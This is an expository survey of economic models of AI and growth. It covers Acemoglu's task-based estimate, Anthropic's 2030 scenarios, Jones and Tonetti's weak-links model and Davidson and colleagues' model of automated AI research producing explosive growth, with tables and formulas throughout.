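The formula compares the economy before and after AI reaches a fixed set of tasks. The annual figure is the total gain divided by ten, and in the eleventh year AI adds nothing further to growth. The gain is therefore a level effect. Aghion and Bunel accept this for the production of goods and services, where they expect the extra growth to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI. The computer boom ended in a similar way, with US labour productivity growth falling to an average of 1.0 percent a year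 between 2008 and 2017.

AI that keeps improving could continue to lower costs after firms adopt it. The economists Jones and Tonetti consider this the main benefit of automation. Firms switch to a machine when it costs about as much as a worker, so the switch itself saves little, and the gain comes later as the machine improves.

Hulten's theorem is also only an approximation, because spending shares change when costs change a lot. Suppose AI lowers the cost of tasks that make up a tenth of spending by 99 percent. If those tasks kept their one-tenth share as the cost fell, productivity would rise by 58 percent. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, people buy about eleven times as much of the cheaper tasks, but at a hundredth of the old cost, so the tasks' share of spending shrinks to about 1 percent. The later savings therefore add little, and productivity rises by only 21 percent.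 With an elasticity of 2, spending shifts towards the cheaper tasks, and productivity ends up almost eleven times as high. If the cost falls by only 20 percent, productivity rises by between 2.1 and 2.5 percent in all three cases.

The oil shocks of the 1970s show how large the error can be. Oil was hard to replace, so its share of spending rose when it became scarce. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, found that allowing for such changes almost tripled the estimated effect of the shocks on world output.

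The approximation is good enough for the small cost savings Acemoglu assumes. His estimate is much more likely to be wrong because its inputs are wrong, or because the formula counts only savings on existing tasks and leaves out new products and discoveries.

### Newer evidence on the inputs

Anthropic published a model of AI's economic effects in September 2026. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) begins with recent measurements that also help test the 2024 estimates.

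Anthropic researchers measured how much working time goes to tasks for which people already use Claude, the company's AI model, at work. In late 2025 the share was 22 percent in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), 1 percent in all others, and 14 percent on average. This is probably an underestimate, because the measure covers only one company's products, gives half weight to use that only assists a worker, and leaves out tasks with little use. Acemoglu's 20 percent therefore looks low for a ten-year forecast, although people may use AI for a task without saving much time.

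Adoption is harder to measure. According to the US Census Bureau, 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, and these firms employed 32 percent of workers. But they used it for only a few tasks, and only some of the time. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that by mid-2026 people were using AI for 10 percent of the work it could affect. This would be 1.4 percent of all work, compared with the 4.6 percent that Acemoglu expected after ten years and the 30 percent implied by Aghion and Bunel's inputs. If the 10 percent is roughly right, adoption would have to slow for Acemoglu's figure to hold.

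The evidence on labour cost savings is closer to the 2024 assumptions. Korinek and colleagues conclude from field trials and studies of leading firms that AI raises productivity by about 35 to 57 percent on the tasks where people use it. Gains of that size lower the labour cost of a task by 26 to 36 percent. Acemoglu's assumption of 27 percent is near the bottom of that range, and Aghion and Bunel's 40 percent is just above it.

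Estimates based on conversations with Claude are much higher, implying that people work about five times as fast. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with Anthropic's, which used the same formula with such data and came to between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points a year. Chat records probably exaggerate the savings because they miss much of the surrounding work. For example, a lawyer may finish a draft in a fifth of the time but still wait for the same court date.

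National statistics cannot yet settle the question. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that US labour productivity grew about 0.7 percentage points a year faster in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release than from 2015 to 2019. That is far more than Acemoglu's formula would predict, but many other things changed after the pandemic. US TFP grew 0.8 percent in 2025, slightly less than the 1 percent that Korinek and colleagues assume for an economy without AI.

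### Anthropic's model and its inputs

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this subject because it sells AI to businesses, and a widespread belief that AI will transform the economy helps it attract customers and investors. The model also relies on data about Anthropic's own product. However, Korinek and colleagues publish their equations, and users can change the inputs in an online version. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which hosts this version, Acemoglu and other outside economists commented on a draft, but the company did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Such a review can find mistakes in the model but cannot confirm its assumptions about 2030.

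The model applies Hulten's reasoning to an economy with capital, wages and unemployment. In the model, AI can affect only cognitive occupations, which account for 62 percent of US employment. Five inputs describe AI in each scenario, and the table gives their values for 2030.

| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
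| Share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Rise in productivity on that work | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of that work that AI does without a person | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent. The range for affected tasks spans the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from the same research, which can also support a figure of 50 percent.

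In the model, a given fall in cost raises TFP by the same amount whether AI replaces or assists a worker. Who earns the income differs greatly, though, because when AI takes over a task, all the pay for that task goes to the owners of capital, even if the saving is tiny. New tasks bring some of the work back to people. In the United States, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but since then there have been only about half as many new tasks as automated ones. The modest scenario continues that recent ratio, while the extreme scenario has no new tasks.

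Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. At that value, if AI makes contract reviews 10 percent cheaper, clients want only about 5 percent more of them, so firms need fewer people to do them. Published estimates of this elasticity range from below 1 to above 1, but the paper does not report how its scenarios would change with a different value.

Displaced workers do not move easily into other jobs. From 2010 to 2019, only 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job took one outside cognitive work. Changing jobs is as hard as it was then in the modest scenario and harder in the other two. Wages also adjust slowly. Each year, pay in cognitive occupations moves halfway to the level at which firms would employ everyone available. Until pay reaches that level, firms lay people off, and the economy loses what those people would have produced.

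### Three scenarios for 2030

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the path without AI | 0 | 1.6 percent | 8.3 percent | 32.4 percent |
| TFP above the path without AI | 0 | 0.7 percent | 3.1 percent | 13.4 percent |
| Capital above the path without AI | 0 | 2.3 percent | 13.8 percent | 56.3 percent |
| Total GDP growth over the past year | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
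| Labour's share of income | 60.0 percent | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8 percent | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

GDP rises much more than TFP because firms need more computers and other capital to do the automated work. In the substantial scenario, the TFP gain adds about 3 percent to output. Capital is 14 percent larger and has a weight of roughly 0.4 in production, so it adds more than 5 percent. Higher unemployment reduces output slightly.

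This makes the scenarios look further from the 2024 estimates than they are. MIT Stone Center converts the TFP gains, which build up over six years, into annual rates of 0.12 percentage points in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the substantial one and 2.10 in the extreme one. The modest rate is somewhat above Acemoglu's 0.07, and the substantial rate is below Aghion and Bunel's 0.68. Only the extreme rate far exceeds what the older formula produced with plausible inputs.

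The approximation in Hulten's theorem makes little difference here. In the extreme scenario, multiplying the inputs gives a TFP gain of 14.4 percent, compared with 13.4 percent from the full model. The large differences between scenarios come almost entirely from what Korinek and colleagues assume about AI's reach, adoption and usefulness.

The 15.4 percent growth rate applies to a single year and should not be extended into later decades. In that scenario, AI already does 30 percent of all work by 2030, and it can never do more than the 62 percent that is cognitive. The model stops at 2030 largely because it leaves out advances in robots that could do physical work.

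Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that they are not predictions. Some commenters on the draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. News coverage can present a scenario as a prediction. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) described an internal model as projecting that US output could approach $44 trillion by 2030, which matches the extreme scenario. In the other two, output is about $34 trillion and $36 trillion.

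### When capital is harder to add

Firms can automate work only as fast as someone builds and pays for the equipment. In the model, the pace of automation depends on how strongly the supply of capital responds to the price firms pay to use it. Korinek and colleagues assume that when this price rises by 1 percent, the capital stock grows by 3 percent. They rerun two of the scenarios with other values for this response.

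| Rise in capital for each 1 percent rise in its price | GDP, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, substantial | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | +6.4 percent | +21.3 percent | −1.6 percent | −9.2 percent |
| 3 percent (main version) | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent | +2.1 percent | +9.7 percent |
| 6 percent | +9.1 percent | +37.2 percent | +3.7 percent | +18.3 percent |
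| Unlimited | +10.0 percent | +43.3 percent | +5.6 percent | +30.1 percent |

All figures are for 2030 and relative to an economy without AI. When capital is hard to add, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario is about a third smaller and average wages fall. Workers have lost tasks to machines, and the machines are too scarce and expensive to make the remaining workers much more productive.

The main version may be optimistic. It assumes a capital response of 3 percent, which Korinek and colleagues say is more than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They defend the figure by arguing that much of the new capital will be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. But the model has only one kind of capital, so it cannot show what would happen if chips were plentiful but power stations were scarce.

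Slow wage adjustment affects workers much more than it affects output. In the extreme scenario, the GDP gain is 36.6 percent if wages adjust immediately and 29.2 percent if they adjust very slowly. With immediate adjustment, pay in cognitive occupations falls 42 percent below its path without AI, and total unemployment is 3.1 percent. With very slow adjustment, pay in those occupations ends up 3 percent above that path, but total unemployment reaches 15.2 percent.

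### Why faster research adds little by 2030

AI also speeds up research in the model, but only by enlarging the economy. The share of GDP spent on research in any given year is the same with or without AI, so research spending rises with GDP. In the extreme scenario, the extra spending raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year. Because this boost comes late, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI.

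The effect would grow over a longer period, but not enormously. Because research has diminishing returns, a permanent increase in research spending raises the level of the stock of ideas but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. If research spending stayed as far above its normal path as it is in 2030 in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas would end up about 10 percent larger after several decades.

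This result depends heavily on a feedback loop that the model leaves out, in which better research improves AI and better AI speeds up research. The model counts any gains from AI improving itself only through the assumed rise in productivity on each task. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate for research is probably a lower bound, and more than one of the outside economists told them it might be too low.

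### What the public expects

In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Other questions covered how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new occupation. Of those surveyed, 52 percent expected AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030. A Nobel-level discovery was expected by 39 percent in the same period, while 40 percent said it would never happen.

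The researchers then ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent by 2030, very close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of the results ran from 3 to 19 percent. The researchers did not ask respondents to forecast growth, so these figures are not the public's own forecasts.

The closeness to the substantial scenario may also be partly a coincidence. The typical cognitive worker's answers about the eight tasks implied that AI would be capable of 71 percent of knowledge work. When the researchers asked such workers about their own jobs, the median answer was 27 percent of their hours. Using the lower figure would cut the calculated productivity gain by more than half. The answers about time savings could bias the results in the opposite direction, because the researchers asked about today's AI and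 used the answers for 2030.

### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risks, politics, business cycles and financial disruption among the forces they omit. No scenario therefore includes opposition to data centres or a pause in AI development, as Axios notes in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. The model also leaves out the possibility that laid-off workers will spend less and so cause layoffs elsewhere, which could make the extreme scenario much worse.

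The model's lack of a financial system matters most in the extreme scenario, where the economy needs 56 percent more capital by 2030 than it would without AI. In the model, that capital becomes available whenever its price rises enough, but real investors have to commit the money before they know whether AI will be as productive as the scenario assumes.

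## A model in which hard-to-automate tasks slow growth

Anthropic's scenarios for 2030 all use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Over longer periods, a growth forecast can depend on this number as much as on how capable AI becomes, because it determines how much the tasks that machines cannot do limit total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set the elasticity at 0.3. In their main simulation, AI continues the automation of the past 70 years and growth speeds up, but income per person in the United States is only 13 percent higher in 2060 than it would have been at a constant growth rate. They describe their March 2026 draft as preliminary, and some of its numbers have changed since.

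Economists call a task a weak link if other tasks cannot replace it. Michael Kremer developed the idea partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Cold weather had made Challenger's rubber seals brittle, and better engines would not have saved the shuttle.

### What happens when some tasks become free

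Suppose some tasks become free and unlimited overnight, while the economy produces the same amount as before of every other task. Jones and Tonetti derive how much total output would rise. Let $F$ be the output of the tasks that become free and $R$ the output of the rest. The standard formula for total output $Y$ is:

$$Y^{\rho} = a_F F^{\rho} + a_R R^{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

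Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, and the weights $a_F$ and $a_R$ reflect the importance of each group of tasks. If markets are competitive, each term on the right, divided by $Y^{\rho}$, equals that group's share of total costs. The tasks that become free have share $s$, and the rest have share $1-s$.

When $\sigma$ is below 1, $\rho$ is negative. As $F$ grows without limit, $F^{\rho}$ therefore shrinks to zero, and only the other term remains:

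$$Y_{\text{new}}^{\rho} = a_R R^{\rho} = (1-s)\,Y^{\rho}$$

Solving for the change in output gives:

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is 1, and output behaves like a traveller's average speed on a journey with several stages. If a stage that takes 2 percent of the time became instantaneous, the average speed would rise by about 2 percent, however slow that stage used to be. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2 percent.

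The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level for other elasticities and cost shares.

| Elasticity | 2 percent of costs | One third | One half | 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 5.1 | 16 | 160,000 |

Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at roughly one third of GDP. They start from workers' share of GDP, which is about two thirds, and suppose that half of it pays for work that someone could do remotely at a computer. With their elasticity of 0.3, AI that did all of this work in unlimited quantities would make the economy only about 19 percent larger.

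Jones has also written an essay on the subject for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In one of its examples, cognitive labour accounts for half of all inputs, and replacing it also raises GDP by 19 percent, which matches an elasticity of 0.2. The gain is the same because the larger role for AI and the lower elasticity happen to offset each other.

The formula probably understates the gain, because it assumes displaced workers stay idle. Suppose cognitive workers moved into the remaining human tasks and doubled their output. With the elasticity at 0.3 and cognitive work at a third of GDP, total output would then rise by about 48 percent instead of 19. The software example covers only what software does today, while much of AI's value could come from tasks that software has never done.

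### Evidence on the elasticity

Nobody directly observes the elasticity of substitution between tasks, so Jones and Tonetti start from studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. One review of this research found an average of 0.3, and two more recent studies estimated 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7.

These estimates of substitution between machines and workers should be an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, a firm can change its mix of tasks, and it can also give some of its workers' tasks to machines. The estimates include both responses, but the elasticity between tasks covers only the change in the mix.

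Output can still grow a lot before reaching a ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.7, making tasks worth half of GDP free would raise output fivefold, compared with 35 percent at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti have changed the elasticity they use, which is now 0.2 according to Bayesian Investor's July 2026 blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth*.

Computers provide a separate test of how easily one input can replace others. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of private business income that goes to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have devoted a growing share of their spending to it as it became cheaper.

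This is good evidence that the elasticity is below 1, but it cannot distinguish 0.3 from 0.8. The share also rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late-1990s boom. AI's share could rise similarly while firms are still finding uses for it.

### Measuring past automation with ChatGPT

Jones and Tonetti also needed to know how quickly machines have taken over human tasks. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the literature on each industry. The tool listed at least 100 essential tasks per industry, such as installing windshields, that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task in selected years.

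On average, machines did about 33 percent of private business tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

Jones and Tonetti use this rate to work out how much people and machines improved at individual tasks. Between 1950 and 2023, TFP in private business grew by 1.2 percent a year, and the part of productivity that makes labour more effective grew by 2.3 percent a year. Automation contributes to that growth because the same workforce can concentrate on fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, the contribution is 1.7 divided by 0.7, or about 2.4 percentage points a year. Subtracting it leaves about −0.1 percent a year for people's own improvement and everything else.

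Almost all TFP growth must then have come from machines:

$$\text{TFP growth} = \text{human and other growth} + \text{capital's share} \times \text{machines' lead}$$

Machines' lead is how much faster they improve than people do at the same kind of work. With capital's share at 0.35, the lead has to be about 3.6 percentage points a year for the right-hand side to reach 1.2 percent. Jones and Tonetti find it plausible that people hardly improved. They suggest that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays today than a graduate was in 1950. Education does not change the result, because official TFP figures already account for it.

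The 3.6 points are a minimum if firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines. In the six industries and groups of industries they studied, the lead was at least 3 points a year. They had put it at 5 points or more in their January draft.

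They then ask what would have happened if firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for new tasks. TFP growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower. Machines would have become so cheap at the third of tasks they already did that firms would have spent almost nothing on them, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. This calculation assumes that inventors would have worked just as hard on machines with fewer uses.

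The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti in January called the key "weak link" in their own work. If the true automation rate was half what ChatGPT reported, machines' lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the theory loses most of its historical support. In the instructions for the car industry, the researchers also mistakenly asked ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task.

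Changing the elasticity also has a large effect. At 0.1, stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated 57 percent of TFP growth. At 0.5, the figure is 134 percent, so productivity would have fallen. At that elasticity, people's performance at individual tasks, combined with other influences on productivity, would have declined by 0.9 percent a year and roughly halved since 1950, which is hard to believe. If the elasticity is 0.5, ChatGPT has probably overestimated automation.

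### Growth to 2060 and beyond

The simulation of the future adds a feedback loop in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. Research has strongly diminishing returns, so a permanent 1 percent increase in research spending eventually adds only about a third of a percent to the stock of ideas. The simulation assumes that people become 0.5 percent better at each task every year, a figure that Jones and Tonetti say they chose "via introspection".

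If machines keep improving at their historical rate, growth in income per person rises from 2.0 percent a year to about 2.5 percent by 2075. Not all of this acceleration comes from automation. To match the past, Jones and Tonetti include an unexplained drag on productivity of 0.6 percent a year, and they let it fade slowly to zero, which also raises growth.

They do not know whether machines will eventually do everything, so they simulate three possibilities.

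| Tasks that people do in the long run | Capital's share of income | Growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to 100 percent | Rises without limit |
| Always 3 percent | Falls to zero | Falls to 0.5 percent a year |
| A share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Settles near 36 percent | Rises very slowly towards 19 percent a year |

In this model, capital earns close to nothing even when machines do 97 percent of tasks, because machine work becomes almost free and nearly all spending goes to the few tasks that only people can do. The economy can then grow only as fast as people get better at those tasks.

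The three paths are almost identical for the first 75 years, so economists could not tell from this century's growth statistics which one the economy was on. Even full automation takes a long time to produce explosive growth. In that case, income becomes infinite in about two centuries, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February.

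The long-run growth rate of 19 percent is sensitive to the strength of the feedback loop. In the March draft, a 1 percent rise in total output eventually raises output per person by 0.95 percent through better ideas and more automation. With population growth of 1 percent a year, this gives long-run growth of 19 percent. If the 0.95 percent were 0.90 percent instead, growth would settle at 9 percent, and if it were more than 1 percent, growth would accelerate without limit.

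The loop's return fell from more than 1 percent in the January draft to slightly less than 1 percent in March. The forecast gain for 2060 changed much less than the long-run outcome did, falling from 19 percent to 13 percent. The May slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) show a corresponding gain of 15 percent. The gain for 2040 was only 4 percent even in the January draft. Whether growth eventually explodes therefore has little bearing on forecasts for the next few decades, as long as machines improve no faster than before.

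### If all machines improved as fast as computers

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a scenario with much faster growth, in which machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry. In that industry, machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, and firms automated about 4 percent of the tasks people still did each year. In the simulation, growth in income per person passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

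In his slides, Jones calls this case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. With the newer numbers, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040.

Weak links delay the explosion even here. Each 1 percent of extra output feeds back to produce about 2.06 percent more. With a feedback loop of that strength and a starting growth rate of 4.2 percent, Roodman's simple formula predicts infinite output in a little over 20 years. In the full simulation it takes about 40 years, because the last tasks done by humans hold output back until machines take them over.

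The simulation's calendar dates deserve little weight because it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the long-run American rate, and no such jump occurred. The result is better read as an estimate of how long a growth explosion would take once machines everywhere started improving as fast as the simulation assumes.

### Whether AI will follow the pattern of past automation

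AI researchers and company leaders often expect large effects on growth within decades or even years. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes their disagreement with economists largely to economists' belief that weak links seriously constrain growth. Bayesian Investor thinks the more important question is how soon machines will remove those constraints. He expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 and believes Jones and Tonetti's model would produce it under his assumptions about automation.

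Bayesian Investor mainly argues that AI has broken with the historical trend. Earlier machines did one job each, but for about the past decade AI systems have been able to apply what they learn in one task to others. The records behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. He cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showing that AI can complete increasingly long tasks. He expects physical work to follow, with robots matching typical human workers at general labour around 2030.

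Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some jobs for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that economic growth requires. Almost all of his disagreement with Jones is about timing. Evidence on how well robots do varied work in unfamiliar places could therefore narrow the disagreement long before GDP statistics do.

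Bayesian Investor is less convincing when he argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour no longer limits output, because he expects other constraints, such as energy, to remain. Suppose inputs that stay fixed account for 5 percent of costs and everything else becomes free. At an elasticity of 0.3, output can rise only 3.6-fold, which takes about five years at 30 percent annual growth. At 0.8, growth could continue at that rate for more than 45 years. Robots could build more power stations, so the outcome would also depend on how quickly the supply of scarce inputs could grow.

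The elasticity might rise if firms reorganise their work. A shop that cannot automate its sales assistants can let customers serve themselves or sell online. Past estimates may miss such changes, especially if AI makes them much more profitable.

Jones and Tonetti partly address this by treating a new way of working as a new procedure for an old task, just as a tractor is a new way to till soil. In their model, reorganisation speeds up automation but leaves the elasticity unchanged. They also considered a version in which firms invent new products that require new tasks, and report that it gave many of the same predictions. Estimates from the studies of machines and workers, which already include some of these adjustments, are still below 1. However, those studies measure how firms responded to ordinary changes in wages and equipment costs, which may be a poor guide to what firms would do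 if most cognitive work became nearly free.

Jones's main evidence for a slow transition is the steadiness of US growth per person, which stayed at about 2 percent a year through electrification, the combustion engine and the internet. He acknowledges that growth may have slowed without such inventions, in which case AI might only sustain the 2 percent for longer. Individual technologies have also taken longer than experts expected. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton recommended that hospitals stop training radiologists. But reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and there are more radiologists today than there were then, and they earn more.

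Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

The order in which machines automate tasks could matter as much as the average speed. Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of goods as the rest of the economy, so machines cannot automate research before they automate everything else. AI might instead transform research long before it can do other work, such as running a kindergarten. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model that possibility in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

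## A model in which automated research makes growth explode

In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. As with Roodman's date, the infinity is not literal. Whether growth could keep accelerating for long enough to transform the economy depends largely on how quickly software research gets harder as software improves.

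### One technology that improves itself

Suppose the stock of computer chips is fixed and only software improves. Let $S$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work AI can do on each chip. In a standard equation that goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995, the growth of $S$ depends on research effort $R$:

$$\text{growth rate of } S = \theta\,\frac{R}{S^{\beta}}$$

The constant $\theta$ sets the overall pace, and $\beta$ measures diminishing returns. Each time software doubles in efficiency, research effort must rise by a factor of $2^{\beta}$ to keep progress at the same rate. When people do the research, progress slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

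If AI does all the research, $R$ rises with $S$, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose software is improving by 40 percent a year when AI takes over the research. If $\beta$ is 2, the growth rate falls to 20 percent once efficiency doubles and to 10 percent after it doubles again. If $\beta$ is 1, the growth rate stays at 40 percent. If $\beta$ is 0.5, it rises to 57 percent after the first doubling and 80 percent after the second.

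A technology can therefore improve itself forever without exploding. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines that could design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in what AI can do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this need not happen if diminishing returns are strong.

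### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

The amount of work AI can do also depends on the number of machines and the quality of their chips. Multiplying these two by software efficiency gives the effective AI workforce. Davidson and colleagues connect it to two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better chips and software allow more AI researchers to run, and these researchers improve both. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more machines and research.

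Whether the loops make growth explode depends on how much further growth a 1 percent increase in the AI workforce causes in total.

- AI does a share $f_S$ of software research, so research effort rises by $f_S$ percent and software eventually improves by $f_S/\beta_S$ percent.
- In the same way, chips improve by $f_H/\beta_H$ percent.
- AI does a share $f_Y$ of the human work in producing final goods and services. Once investment has caught up, output and the stock of machines are $f_Y$ percent larger.
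- General research raises TFP by $f_A/\beta_A$ percent. The higher productivity also pays for more machines, so output rises by $f_A/((1-\alpha)\beta_A)$ percent, where $1-\alpha$ is labour's share of income.

Growth explodes if the four effects add up to more than the original 1 percent:

$$f_Y + \frac{f_S}{\beta_S} + \frac{f_H}{\beta_H} + \frac{f_A}{(1-\alpha)\,\beta_A} > 1$$

If the sum is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate, and if it is less than 1, growth slows.

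Davidson and colleagues set $\beta$ at about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for general research. The table uses these values, with labour's share at two thirds.

| Work that AI does | Software | Chips | General research | Production | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software research | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20 percent of chip research | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All software research and 5 percent of everything else | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.32 |
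| The same, with $\beta_S$ doubled to 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.82 |

The third row corresponds to the simulation that explodes within six years. Most of its margin above 1 comes from chips, because chip research has had unusually weak diminishing returns. But the margin disappears if $\beta_S$ is higher than about 1.5, so the explosion depends on an estimate that could easily be wrong by enough to prevent it.

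### How firm the estimates of diminishing returns are

Economists usually estimate $\beta$ by comparing a technology's growth rate with the growth rate of research effort. If the technology has improved at a steady rate while research effort has grown, the extra effort must have just offset the increasing difficulty. Dividing the first growth rate by the second then gives the return to research, $1/\beta$.

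The values for chips and general research match estimates that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2020. They found a return of about one third for the whole US economy. The return for chips was about 5, because efficiency doubled roughly every 18 months while the research workforce grew a fifth as fast. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that the chip estimate assumes chip research gained nothing from discoveries in other industries.

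The chip estimate may also be too high for the future. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) starts with the same return of 5 and lowers it to 3, because human thinking is only part of what chip research needs. It then doubles this to 6, because better chips also allow more capable AI, and reduces it to about 4, because the easiest ideas are running out. These adjustments are rough. Chips may also be approaching the limits of current methods, but even if the return were 1, the sum in the main scenario would be about 1.12.

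The estimate for general research matters even less. Work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu suggests a return of about 0.6 after allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grew. Using that figure raises the sum by only 0.02.

Software is much more important, and estimates of its return vary widely. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) measured how much less computing power newer versions of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, needed to play as well as older ones between 2013 and 2024. They found a return of 0.83. Progress in chess is unusually clear to measure, but chess is a narrow problem, and Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. Epoch AI used a return of 1.25 in its GATE model, based on the same researchers' results across several kinds of software.

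Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares the chess estimate with others by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill and by Davidson and Houlden, and adds a new one. The computing power needed for a given AI task has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold, which implies a return of 1.07.

| Estimate | Return to software research | Range | Sum with 5 percent automation elsewhere |
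|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Tadepalli, AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 1.39 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 1.58 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 2.21 |

All five central estimates produce an explosion in this scenario. At the low end of the range, three of them do not.

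The ranges probably understate the uncertainty, because researchers do not know what to count as research effort. In a new field, the few leading teams may grow much faster than the whole field, so counting only those teams gives a lower return. Past software progress also relied on growing computing power for experiments, and leaving that out makes the return to researchers' work look too high. Erdil and colleagues report that their measures of effort often predict progress no better than assuming that effort has no effect.

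### Why crossing the threshold does not set a date

The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but the date also depends on the starting growth rate and the strength of the loop, as in Roodman's equation. Suppose AI takes over all software research when software efficiency is tripling every year, and no other loop operates. Progress then takes about 17 years to become ten times as fast if the return to research is 1.05, and less than two years if the return is 1.9.

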